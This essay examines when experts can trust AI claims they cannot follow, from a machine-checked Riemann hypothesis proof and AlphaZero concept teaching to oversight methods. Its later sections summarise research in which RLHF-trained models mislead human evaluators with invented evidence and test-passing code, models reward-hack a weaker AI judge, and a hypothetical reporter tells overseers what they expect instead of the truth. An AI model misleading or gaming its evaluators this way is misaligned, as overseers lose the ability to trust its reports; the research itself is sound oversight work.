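In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says he believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks mathematicians sharpen their intuition by trying and failing to refute a claim. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it crosses at two at most, an insight that a checker's certificate doesn't give.

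Hales cares most about the "unparalleled reliability" of mathematics in support of science and civilization. By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is as good as any other.

Hales has the better case on whether to believe the theorem. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check, and a determined sceptic can write her own checker, so she doesn't have to take Alpöge's word or Claude's. Most mathematicians have never read the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and rely on the few who have. In Hardwig's terms, that chain of trust ends with people who have the evidence, whereas for the Riemann hypothesis it ends with programs that people have excellent grounds for trusting. The hypothesis is true, and De Toffoli and Duede's objection is best read as a complaint that nobody understands why.

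Mathematicians can make good use of a theorem whose proof they don't understand. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers and showed that it never errs if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. Claude and Alpöge have now proved the hypothesis, and anyone can use the test without knowing how their proof works.

Machine-checked proofs don't give mathematicians everything they want. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say that mathematicians want to generalise a result, connect it with other fields and improve the concepts behind it. A number theorist who wonders whether Alpöge's method would work on a neighbouring problem can't judge that from a certificate. If she asked Claude and it replied with another formal proof, she could check it, but if it said only that the method looked promising, she would have to defer to its judgment.

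Explanations that AI systems write for people do not easily solve the problem of proofs that no mathematician has read. Avigad and colleagues call OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof mostly incomprehensible, although they have little doubt that the result is correct. Anyone who did learn from it would be studying an argument that the Lean check does not cover. Readers may trust such a text because it accompanies a verified theorem.

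AI proofs may also become harder to follow as the problems become harder. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that the more complex a proposition is, the more likely an AI system is to prove it differently from people. One plausible reason is that the AI treats every result it can cite as equally useful, while people give some results more weight. The paper also cites the Leiden Declaration, 2026 guidelines on AI in mathematics, which gives proof the dual purpose of "certainty and understanding".

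### Prizes and conferences

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Under the institute's 2018 rules, a solution must appear in a recognised publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. These rules don't explicitly require anyone to understand the proof, but a journal would presumably want a paper, and Alpöge released only code. The institute had not yet recognised the proof on 25 November (Radar Digital, 2026, *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean*). Mathematicians who side with De Toffoli and Duede might accept that the theorem is true but still say that nobody has given a proof that deserves the prize.

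STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission to its 2027 conference to include a video in which an author explains the work, although authors and reviewers may both use AI. Its programme committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that this is needed because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Alpöge would have struggled to make such a video in November, because he released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics in it.

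A video doesn't show that a proof is correct, and an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote for her, like the well-coached witness in Goldman's warning. Reviewers would detect this more easily if they could ask her questions. Still, when a paper comes with a formal proof and someone has confirmed its statement, reviewers don't have to look for errors in the argument and can focus on whether the author understands it.

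## Whether experts can learn the missing concepts

To learn about germs, a surgeon in 1800 would have needed a teacher who already understood them. If no person has the concept behind an AI system's claim, an expert can learn that concept only from the system. An expert who learned it could check many of the system's claims herself and would not have to defer on those.

### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

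The most direct attempt to teach experts the concepts they are missing comes from chess. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that the program used and people did not, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

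AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers, called *activations*, and the program searches ahead through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that each concept corresponds to a weighted sum of the activations, which is higher when the concept is more strongly present. They took a continuation that AlphaZero chose and several that its search had scored lower, then looked for weights that made the sum at least as high for the chosen continuation as for the others at every step. Many sets of weights can meet this condition, so the researchers favoured those in which most weights are zero. For plans that work by preventing something, they instead required the sum to be no higher for the chosen continuation than for the others.

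This gave them many candidates, including ideas that chess players already know and others that apply to only one position. They used two filters to narrow the list.

The *teachability* filter tested whether another program could learn each candidate concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with that of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

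To filter for *novelty*, the researchers tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from patterns in grandmasters' games and again from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of candidates survived both filters.

### What the four grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four of the surviving concepts, usually four per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

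| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with his bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakened Black's king, then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade players normally avoid. White has the better position afterwards only because that pawn has moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's play, and two of four afterwards.

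Schut and colleagues describe this concept in words but warn that their description may not capture it. They also say it isn't clear exactly what the concept's example positions have in common. So the grandmaster may have learned to use an idea that nobody can state. KataGo's developer expects much the same of Go professionals.

The evidence is thin, though. The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. That gain is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but scores change by whole puzzles, so this pattern of results implies a standard error of at least 0.3. Each grandmaster also had a different set of concepts, so nobody knows whether a second player would have learned the same ones.

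The comparison is also weak because it had no control for the grandmasters. The researchers did check that the student program learned more from a concept's own positions than from random ones. The grandmasters may have improved simply because seeing a dozen surprising solutions made them look harder for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who search for unusual ideas all the time. Someone could test it by showing other grandmasters unrelated examples of AlphaZero's play and seeing whether they improve as much.

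The study also does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker version of the program had already learned from examples. This filter would have removed any idea too hard to teach that way, and experts may need the most help with those ideas.

### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have tried to learn from programs on a much larger scale. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 moves that professionals played from 2015 to 2019. Before strong programs became public in 2017, the average move left a player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. The gap then shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%, and it shrank more among younger players. Professionals can't use programs during official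 games, so they must have learned something they could use unaided.

Go players might have improved after AlphaGo only by memorising the programs' moves. Human moves have matched those of programs much more often since 2017, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that players copy them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply. It also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the program's first choice, and among replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence no one has played before.

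Players also became better at inventing moves. Before the programs arrived, a move that took a game into a new sequence scored 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards it scored only 0.09 points lower. Copying probably explains part of this improvement, but it can't explain all of it.

*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), an earlier study of what players need to see in order to learn, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals. It found that their play hardly improved after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, which gave them a few games to study but no access to the program's analysis. Their play clearly improved after October 2017, when the free program Leela Zero began to show them its candidate moves, its estimate of the chance of winning after each, and how it expected play to continue. Professionals doing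 military service, who had little access to the programs, showed no such improvement.

The researchers conclude that people learn from an AI system's reasoning and not from its moves alone. But win estimates and continuations are not explanations in the usual sense. Choi and colleagues note that such a program can show a player whether a choice is good but not why. Leela Zero gave players quick feedback on any move they tried, which is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition. The study didn't test explanations in words. The players in military service played at most about one official match a month, so some of the difference may reflect lack of practice.

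After ten years of learning, human Go players still have not caught up with AI. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has passed 3,900 on the Elo scale of playing strength, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would beat it about once in 1,600 games.

### Passing a machine's discovery on

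A few experts could teach many others if people can pass on what they learn from a machine. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested this with 1,155 people in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026). The participants collected points by choosing ten moves through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. Only one of the 600 people in groups without machines discovered it, while a program trained on 1,000 networks discovered it in under five minutes.

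In 15 other groups, the first generation had five people and three of these programs. Each later generation had eight people, who chose a player from the previous generation to watch and imitate. In nine of the 15 groups, people were still using the strategy in the fifth generation. About 30% to 50% of the players in these later generations also described the strategy in writing, though they had seen only other players' moves.

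Brinkmann and colleagues think a machine's discovery will last among people if they would rarely find it themselves, can learn it easily and can see that it works. Their experiment made the last two conditions easy to meet. The strategy relied on an idea every adult already has, accepting a loss now for a larger gain later. Players could also see each demonstrator's average score, and 87% chose the highest scorer. The paper gives AlphaFold as the opposite case, because its predictions haven't yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

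### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Number theorists have learned from at least one major AI proof. On 6 October 2026, six weeks before the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. The full hypothesis says that the zeta function's important zeros all have real part 1/2. The weaker version says only that their real parts all stay below some fixed number less than 1, such as 0.9. With a bound of 0.9, the error in the formula for counting primes up to x would grow no faster than roughly x^0.9, compared with roughly the square root of x under the full hypothesis. Still, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

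This proof required no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of the techniques came from Dunn and Radziwiłł's own work, and the two studied the proof with other number theorists. They already knew the individual ideas and only had to learn how these fitted together. Within two weeks of the announcement, Quanta Magazine reported that human experts had unpacked the proof.

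This is encouraging, but these readers were not missing a concept in the strict sense. The same is largely true of the grandmasters, who already knew the elements of AlphaZero's plan and were surprised by the combination. Experts have learned new combinations of familiar ideas from AI systems, but there is much less evidence that they can learn an idea as foreign to them as bacteria were to the surgeon.

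Experts have had more trouble with an AI proof in fluid dynamics. The first paper about it, by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, appeared in September 2026. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), they used machines to decipher the proof and compared the resulting statements with its formal certificate. They explicitly do not claim to have verified that the construction is correct.

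### Why Tao wants mathematicians to digest proofs

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that mathematicians should give less credit for producing proofs and more for digesting them. He argues that solving as many open problems as possible isn't enough. Some solutions will be wrong, so someone must verify them. A verified proof may still be unreadable, so someone must explain it. Other mathematicians must then absorb the result into their own work. Finally, textbooks must present it in its most natural form, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

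In the past, a person who solved a hard problem usually understood the solution and could teach it. AI systems can now solve hard problems without helping people understand or teach the solutions. Tao predicts "proof indigestion", in which proofs accumulate faster than people can check them, write them up, review them and work them into the theory.

He argues that human understanding matters in practice because many applications become possible only after people have digested a theory, and because AI systems learned mathematics from theories that people had reworked over centuries. His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even if a computer had verified it.

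That is a sensible standard for a contribution to mathematics, but the Riemann hypothesis shows that it is not a sensible standard for whether to believe a theorem. Mathematicians began trying to explain its proof almost at once. On 1 December, hundreds of them filled a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. McBurnett lists several written efforts. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that identifies the steps taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map that links the argument to the lines of Lean code. Rubinstein followed his 265-page guide with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof.

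These accounts may not be enough, because the best concepts for understanding the proof may not exist yet. Alpöge thinks the proof's difficulty shows that mathematicians lack the right definitions. If so, they can't learn the missing concepts just by studying Claude's argument. A person, or perhaps another AI system, would have to use the argument to invent them.

### Teaching is slower than production

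OpenAI announced its 377 results on a single day. If one group of specialists needed two weeks to unpack each result, as with the quasi-Riemann proof, the group would need more than 14 years to get through them all. Many groups can work at once, but each result has to go to people in the right specialty, and they have other work.

The Riemann proof shows the same imbalance. Within ten days of its release, the company Axiom had extended the proof's method to whole families of related number systems, although the extension still depended on three published theorems, according to McBurnett. At that point, readers of the human-readable guides still had to take important steps of the original proof on trust. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) predicts that libraries of machine-checked proofs will grow faster than anyone can read them, and leaves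 open in what sense mathematicians know a result if none of them has read the proof.

AI tools can also speed up reading. About ninety people and their coding agents examined Masullo's 940-page human-written attempt to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. But they were looking for a fatal flaw, which is easier than learning why a correct proof works.

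Experts don't need to learn every result, because one concept can help them judge many. A surgeon who learned about bacteria, for example, could judge advice on washing hands, cleaning wounds, isolating patients and boiling instruments. Teaching is therefore most worthwhile for ideas that an AI system uses often. It helps least with a single long calculation, or when developers replace the system before experts have learned how it works.

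### Lessons that leave out the real reasons

An account simple enough to teach may differ from the reasoning that produced the claim. Schut and colleagues had some protection against this because they took their concepts from AlphaZero's own activations. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also reports a test of the method on chess concepts that people had already labelled. Strengthening the activations for one of these concepts could improve AlphaZero's performance on puzzles that required it, which suggests that such concepts affect its choices.

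The grandmasters, however, saw only positions and continuations, so they could have learned a different rule that happened to give the same moves. This should matter more to an evaluator than to a player who only wants a rule that wins, because a rule that matches the system's choices in ordinary cases may fail in unusual ones, where the evaluator most needs to know whether to trust the system.

### Learning to agree

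Teaching can make an expert more accurate but her endorsement less informative. The specialist from the earlier example gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and her errors are independent of those of an AI system that gets 950 right. When the two agree, they are right 98.7% of the time, and she disagrees with the system on 40 of its 50 mistakes.

Suppose the system now teaches her to reason as it does. She gets 900 questions right but shares 45 of the system's 50 mistakes. They agree on 940 questions and are right on 895 of those, or 95.2%. She now disagrees with the system on only five of its mistakes. The teaching helps patients who see her alone but hurts a hospital that relies on her to catch the system's errors.

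The chess study counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, so a grandmaster who had learned one of the program's mistakes would have scored a point for repeating it. This hardly matters in chess, where AlphaZero is far stronger than any person and the result of a game can reveal a mistake, but it would matter in medicine, where a system's mistakes can harm patients before anyone notices.

Experts can keep some independence by learning from outcomes instead of from the system's answers. To learn the ECG pattern that reveals a weak heart, a cardiologist could study ECGs alongside the patients' ultrasound results. She should include cases the network got wrong. She might still make some of the network's mistakes, but she would not be learning them from it.

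### Feeling taught

An expert may also overestimate how much she has learned from a lesson. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants had mistaken familiarity with the devices for an ability to explain them, and they rated their understanding lower after trying to write out how the devices worked.

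Well-written AI explanations may encourage the same mistake. Tao points out that in a human proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows where the author struggled and where the reader should slow down. An AI system may present the hard steps as smoothly as the routine ones, which makes the text "easy to read and hard to learn from". As a young man, Tao struggled through the mathematician Jean Bourgain's difficult papers, and he says this taught him how Bourgain thought.

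One of the grandmasters may have had this experience. Schut and colleagues describe a concept in which AlphaZero values space and active pieces above winning back a pawn. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round, read its continuation and wrote that it "seems convincing to me". In a later puzzle on the same concept, he considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it. One puzzle proves little, and the opposite may also have happened. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because they had learned the idea but didn't yet trust it.

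New problems are therefore a better test of understanding than an expert's own report. A mathematician who has studied an AI proof could try to adapt it to a related theorem, or give the talk that Tao recommends and answer questions she hasn't prepared for. If an expert's job is to check an AI system, a more relevant test would be to make one step of its argument invalid and see whether she notices.

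## Claims that neither experiment nor proof can settle

Anyone who plants a mistake in an argument can tell whether an expert has found it, but for some claims nobody will know the answer for decades. Suppose a finance minister asks an AI system for a 30-year plan to raise her country's living standards. The plan would close two ports and replace the income tax with a land tax, and her economists can't follow its reasons for doing both at once. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) uses a long public policy report as an example of work on which people struggle to give an AI system good feedback.

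A dam designed by an AI system is hard to judge for a different reason. Engineers understand what the dam should do and can test its concrete, but the key claim is that it will fail less than once in 10,000 years. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, they would need about 30,000 years of failure-free operation, such as 300 identical dams each standing for a century. If they watched 100 dams for ten years, they would have a 37% chance of seeing no failure even if the true failure rate were ten times the claimed rate.

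An AI system might also examine a newer one and report that it can safely run a power grid. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* warns that if models write millions of lines of code that people can't parse, it could become very difficult to tell whether the models are acting as intended. Engineers can try the new system on a simulated grid, but it may behave differently on the real one.

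### What the precedents had

Biologists use AlphaFold's structures, cardiologists use a network that detects a pattern in ECGs that they can't see, and mathematicians accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they don't yet understand. Someone might argue that the minister should accept her plan on the same basis. The table compares the cases.

| | Do experts understand the claim? | Is there an independent check? | Is feedback quick? | Are there many similar cases? | Is the system free of incentives to win approval? |
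|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's structure of an ordinary protein | Yes | Yes, a laboratory measurement | Months | Yes | Yes, it learned from measured structures |
| ECG network's warning of a weak heart | Yes | Yes, an ultrasound | Weeks | Yes | Yes, it learned from ultrasound results |
| Machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, the statement is short | Yes, several proof checkers | Hours | Not needed | No, but persuasion doesn't affect a proof checker |
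| 30-year economic plan | In part | No | No | No | No, if it learned from people's ratings |
| Dam that should almost never fail | Yes | Only for its parts | No | Few | No, if it learned from people's ratings |
| Report that another AI system is safe | In part, since "safe" is vague | Only in tests | Sometimes | Some, but each new system differs | No, if it learned from people's ratings |

In each precedent, experts could support the claim without relying on the system's reasoning. They had either a test of the claim itself, as with the Riemann hypothesis, or a record of similar cases, as with most of AlphaFold's structures. The minister has neither for her plan, so the precedents don't justify accepting it.

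A system can succeed in mathematics even if most of its ideas are wrong, because a proof checker easily rejects failed attempts. Most of the proteins designed with GPT-6.2 also failed, but laboratory tests could identify the ones that worked. The minister has only one plan and no laboratory in which to test it. This weakens the argument that general-purpose models carry their abilities from one field to another, so if Claude could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, its economic advice is probably worth something too.

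She can't wait for certainty either, since rejecting the plan is also a decision, and her economists' 30-year plans are no easier to test. She could ask the system for predictions that can be checked soon, such as how much traffic the remaining ports will handle next year. Several correct predictions would be good evidence that it understands ports. They would be weaker evidence about the plan's 25th year, because a country that borrows heavily can look prosperous until the debts fall due.

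### Asking the system what it knows

The minister could ask the system that wrote the plan how the plan will end, since the system may have worked that out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why she might not get a true answer.

In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best to them. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, and the video would still look perfect.

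To predict that video reliably, the predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a *reporter*, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train the reporter on simple cases, where people are certain what happened, and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

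This training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's calculations into an answer in human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. People are right in the simple cases, so both reporters give the same answers and score equally. If the system later swaps the diamond in a way no person could detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. If people mislabel training cases, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats their mistakes.

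A reporter trained on economists' judgments could fail the minister in the same way. If she asked whether the plan would leave pensioners poorer in 2050, a human simulator would give the answer her economists would reach after reading the plan. She would be hearing her economists' opinion again while believing it came from a better-informed source.

### Why better experts delay the problem

Developers could try to solve this by having better-informed people label the training cases. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to do so and look for a way each could fail.

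The first proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool the observers. He knows what he did, so he can correctly label cases that the observers would get wrong, and a reporter that copied the observers would be marked wrong on those cases. But a reporter could still get every case right by simulating a more careful observer who looks for every trick people know. It would give a wrong answer once the system used a trick based on physics that nobody knows.

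Christiano and colleagues then give people AI assistants that teach them new science. This lets people label harder cases correctly, so the reporter has to simulate someone better informed. It can still fail wherever the predictor uses knowledge that even this person lacks. They think such knowledge may always exist, because learning to predict can take fewer resources than learning to explain. For example, training a more powerful AlphaFold might take far fewer resources than training a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

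Better experts help because they are harder to fool. A panel of Nobel laureates would catch errors that the minister's staff miss. But a reporter trained on the laureates' judgments would still get a perfect score by predicting what they believe, whether or not they are right.

This argument describes what could happen. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, and they look for worst cases because they want a method that still works when AI systems are far ahead of people. They consider only questions with plain factual answers, such as whether a diamond is in a room. Even a perfect direct translator couldn't settle whether the minister's plan is good if people disagree about what a good plan is.

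### Training on approval

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this training affects the people who check the answers. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the results.

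| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were barely more accurate than before. The reading models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators thought of. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

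The ratings caused the problem, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models were right more often and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. However, the evaluators had the concepts they needed but only three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The study also did not compare evaluators of different skill, so it can't show how well specialists would resist being fooled. Checking the answers may not protect specialists either. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people became more confident in an AI system's answers after looking into them online, even when the answers were wrong.

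Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. An earlier version of their method had been almost perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on the model trained in the ordinary way, the method did little better than guessing. A detector that catches planted faults may therefore miss faults that arise on their own, which matters to anyone judging whether another AI system is safe.

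An AI judge can be misled in the same way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model accepted its answer. The weaker model accepted more and more answers, while the share that were correct peaked and then fell. The researchers could see the fall only because they had the correct answers.

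### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed *debate* as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Two copies of a system defend opposite answers to a question, a person decides which copy won, and developers train the system to win. A minister judging an AI's plan, for example, wouldn't have to follow all of it, because the opposing copy would direct her to its weakest step. The method depends on a lie being harder to defend than to refute.

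*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. They argued over two possible answers to a question about a science fiction story that the judge had not read, and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. When a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, judges were right 74% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

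The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. In 52% of the mistakes made with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser. An opponent would have had every reason to quote that evidence. But these judges lacked only the text and could understand any passage they were shown. A quotation wouldn't help a judge who lacked the concept it used.

Later experiments gave the judges a more realistic disadvantage. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which judges already held mainstream or sceptical beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half began with a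 false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consulting a single AI adviser did not improve accuracy.

The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is less impressive than it looks, because each question had two possible answers and judges who guessed again would have risen to about 50%. With roughly 90 people in the group, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Panels that combined several judges' votes, giving more weight to confident ones, did better but still reached only 65.3%. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance.

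Judges also respond to how debaters argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories, then changed one side's speeches by adding jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a misleading early emphasis. Among 369 judges, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They altered the honest side as often as the dishonest one, so the shift did not favour the truth. They kept only alterations that had swayed at least one AI judge, which probably made the effect larger. But training a system to win debates would also select for whatever swayed its judges.

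Kenton and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model to debate. One copy solved a maths problem, and another argued that the solution was wrong. At first the critic won almost every debate by making longer and longer speeches, because the AI judge favoured length. Once the researchers limited critiques to 150 words, debate worked better than training on the judge's approval alone. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate, and fell much less afterwards. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on the correct answers. The researchers found the word limit by trial and error on problems with known answers, which the minister doesn't have.

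Debate assumes that an expert can judge the step on which the two sides disagree. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes the hope that a judge could sometimes assess an argument's logical structure even when its content is too arcane. This would help if one side contradicted itself. But if a surgeon in 1800 had heard one speaker reason validly from the premise that invisible living things cause infection, and another reason validly from the premise that they don't, he could not have worked out from the logic alone which premise was true.

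A long argument may also contain a mistake that neither debater can find. Suppose one side defends the minister's plan in 1,000 steps, and the other side has good reason to think the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. To the judge, the argument looks the same as a sound one. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists a solution to this problem and good human input among the things debate still needs. Irving thinks experiments since the original proposal have been too weak to detect the problem.

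### AI-written critiques

A less demanding method is to have one AI system criticise another's answer and then let the expert decide. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with AI judges on programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, adding a critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts and reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

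The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of trusting them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the study, recommends testing for both conditions before using the method on a new kind of problem. Researchers can test for them when the problem is about programs, because they can run the programs, but they can't measure whether a critic is better than economists at recognising a bad 30-year plan.

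AI reviewers can already find faults that specialists recognise as real. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by evidence. On a measure that combined all three, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made.

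The AI reviewers' criticisms were more often incorrect than the best human reviewer's, partly because the models didn't know the conventions of a subfield. Different AI reviewers made the same points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for different people, so using several AI reviewers may add little beyond using one. Because the scientists decided which criticisms were correct, they might have judged a correct criticism to be wrong if it relied on a concept they didn't know.

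A critique can also influence the experts who are supposed to judge it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a machine learning paper that conference reviewers had rated 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who had all read the same AI-written critique rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. They may have agreed because the critique was good or because it directed them all to the same issues, and we can't tell which from four ratings. If it was because they were directed to the same issues, a panel that reads one critique provides something closer to one opinion than four.

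An expert who uses AI-written critiques must be able to tell whether the faults the critic reports are real. She must also decide what it means when the critic finds none. If the critic catches most bad dam designs, it is reassuring when it finds no faults in a new one, but measuring how many it catches requires a set of designs already known to be bad.

### Ruling out answers one field at a time

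Some questions cross so many specialties that no expert can answer them, but a specialist may still be able to say that the answer lies outside her field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such statements.

Suppose every patient has five possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty, and exactly one is right. For each patient, researchers pick one of the five specialists at random and ask her only whether the diagnosis from her field is right. If she says yes, they have the answer. If she says no, she has ruled out one of the four wrong diagnoses, each equally likely to be the one ruled out.

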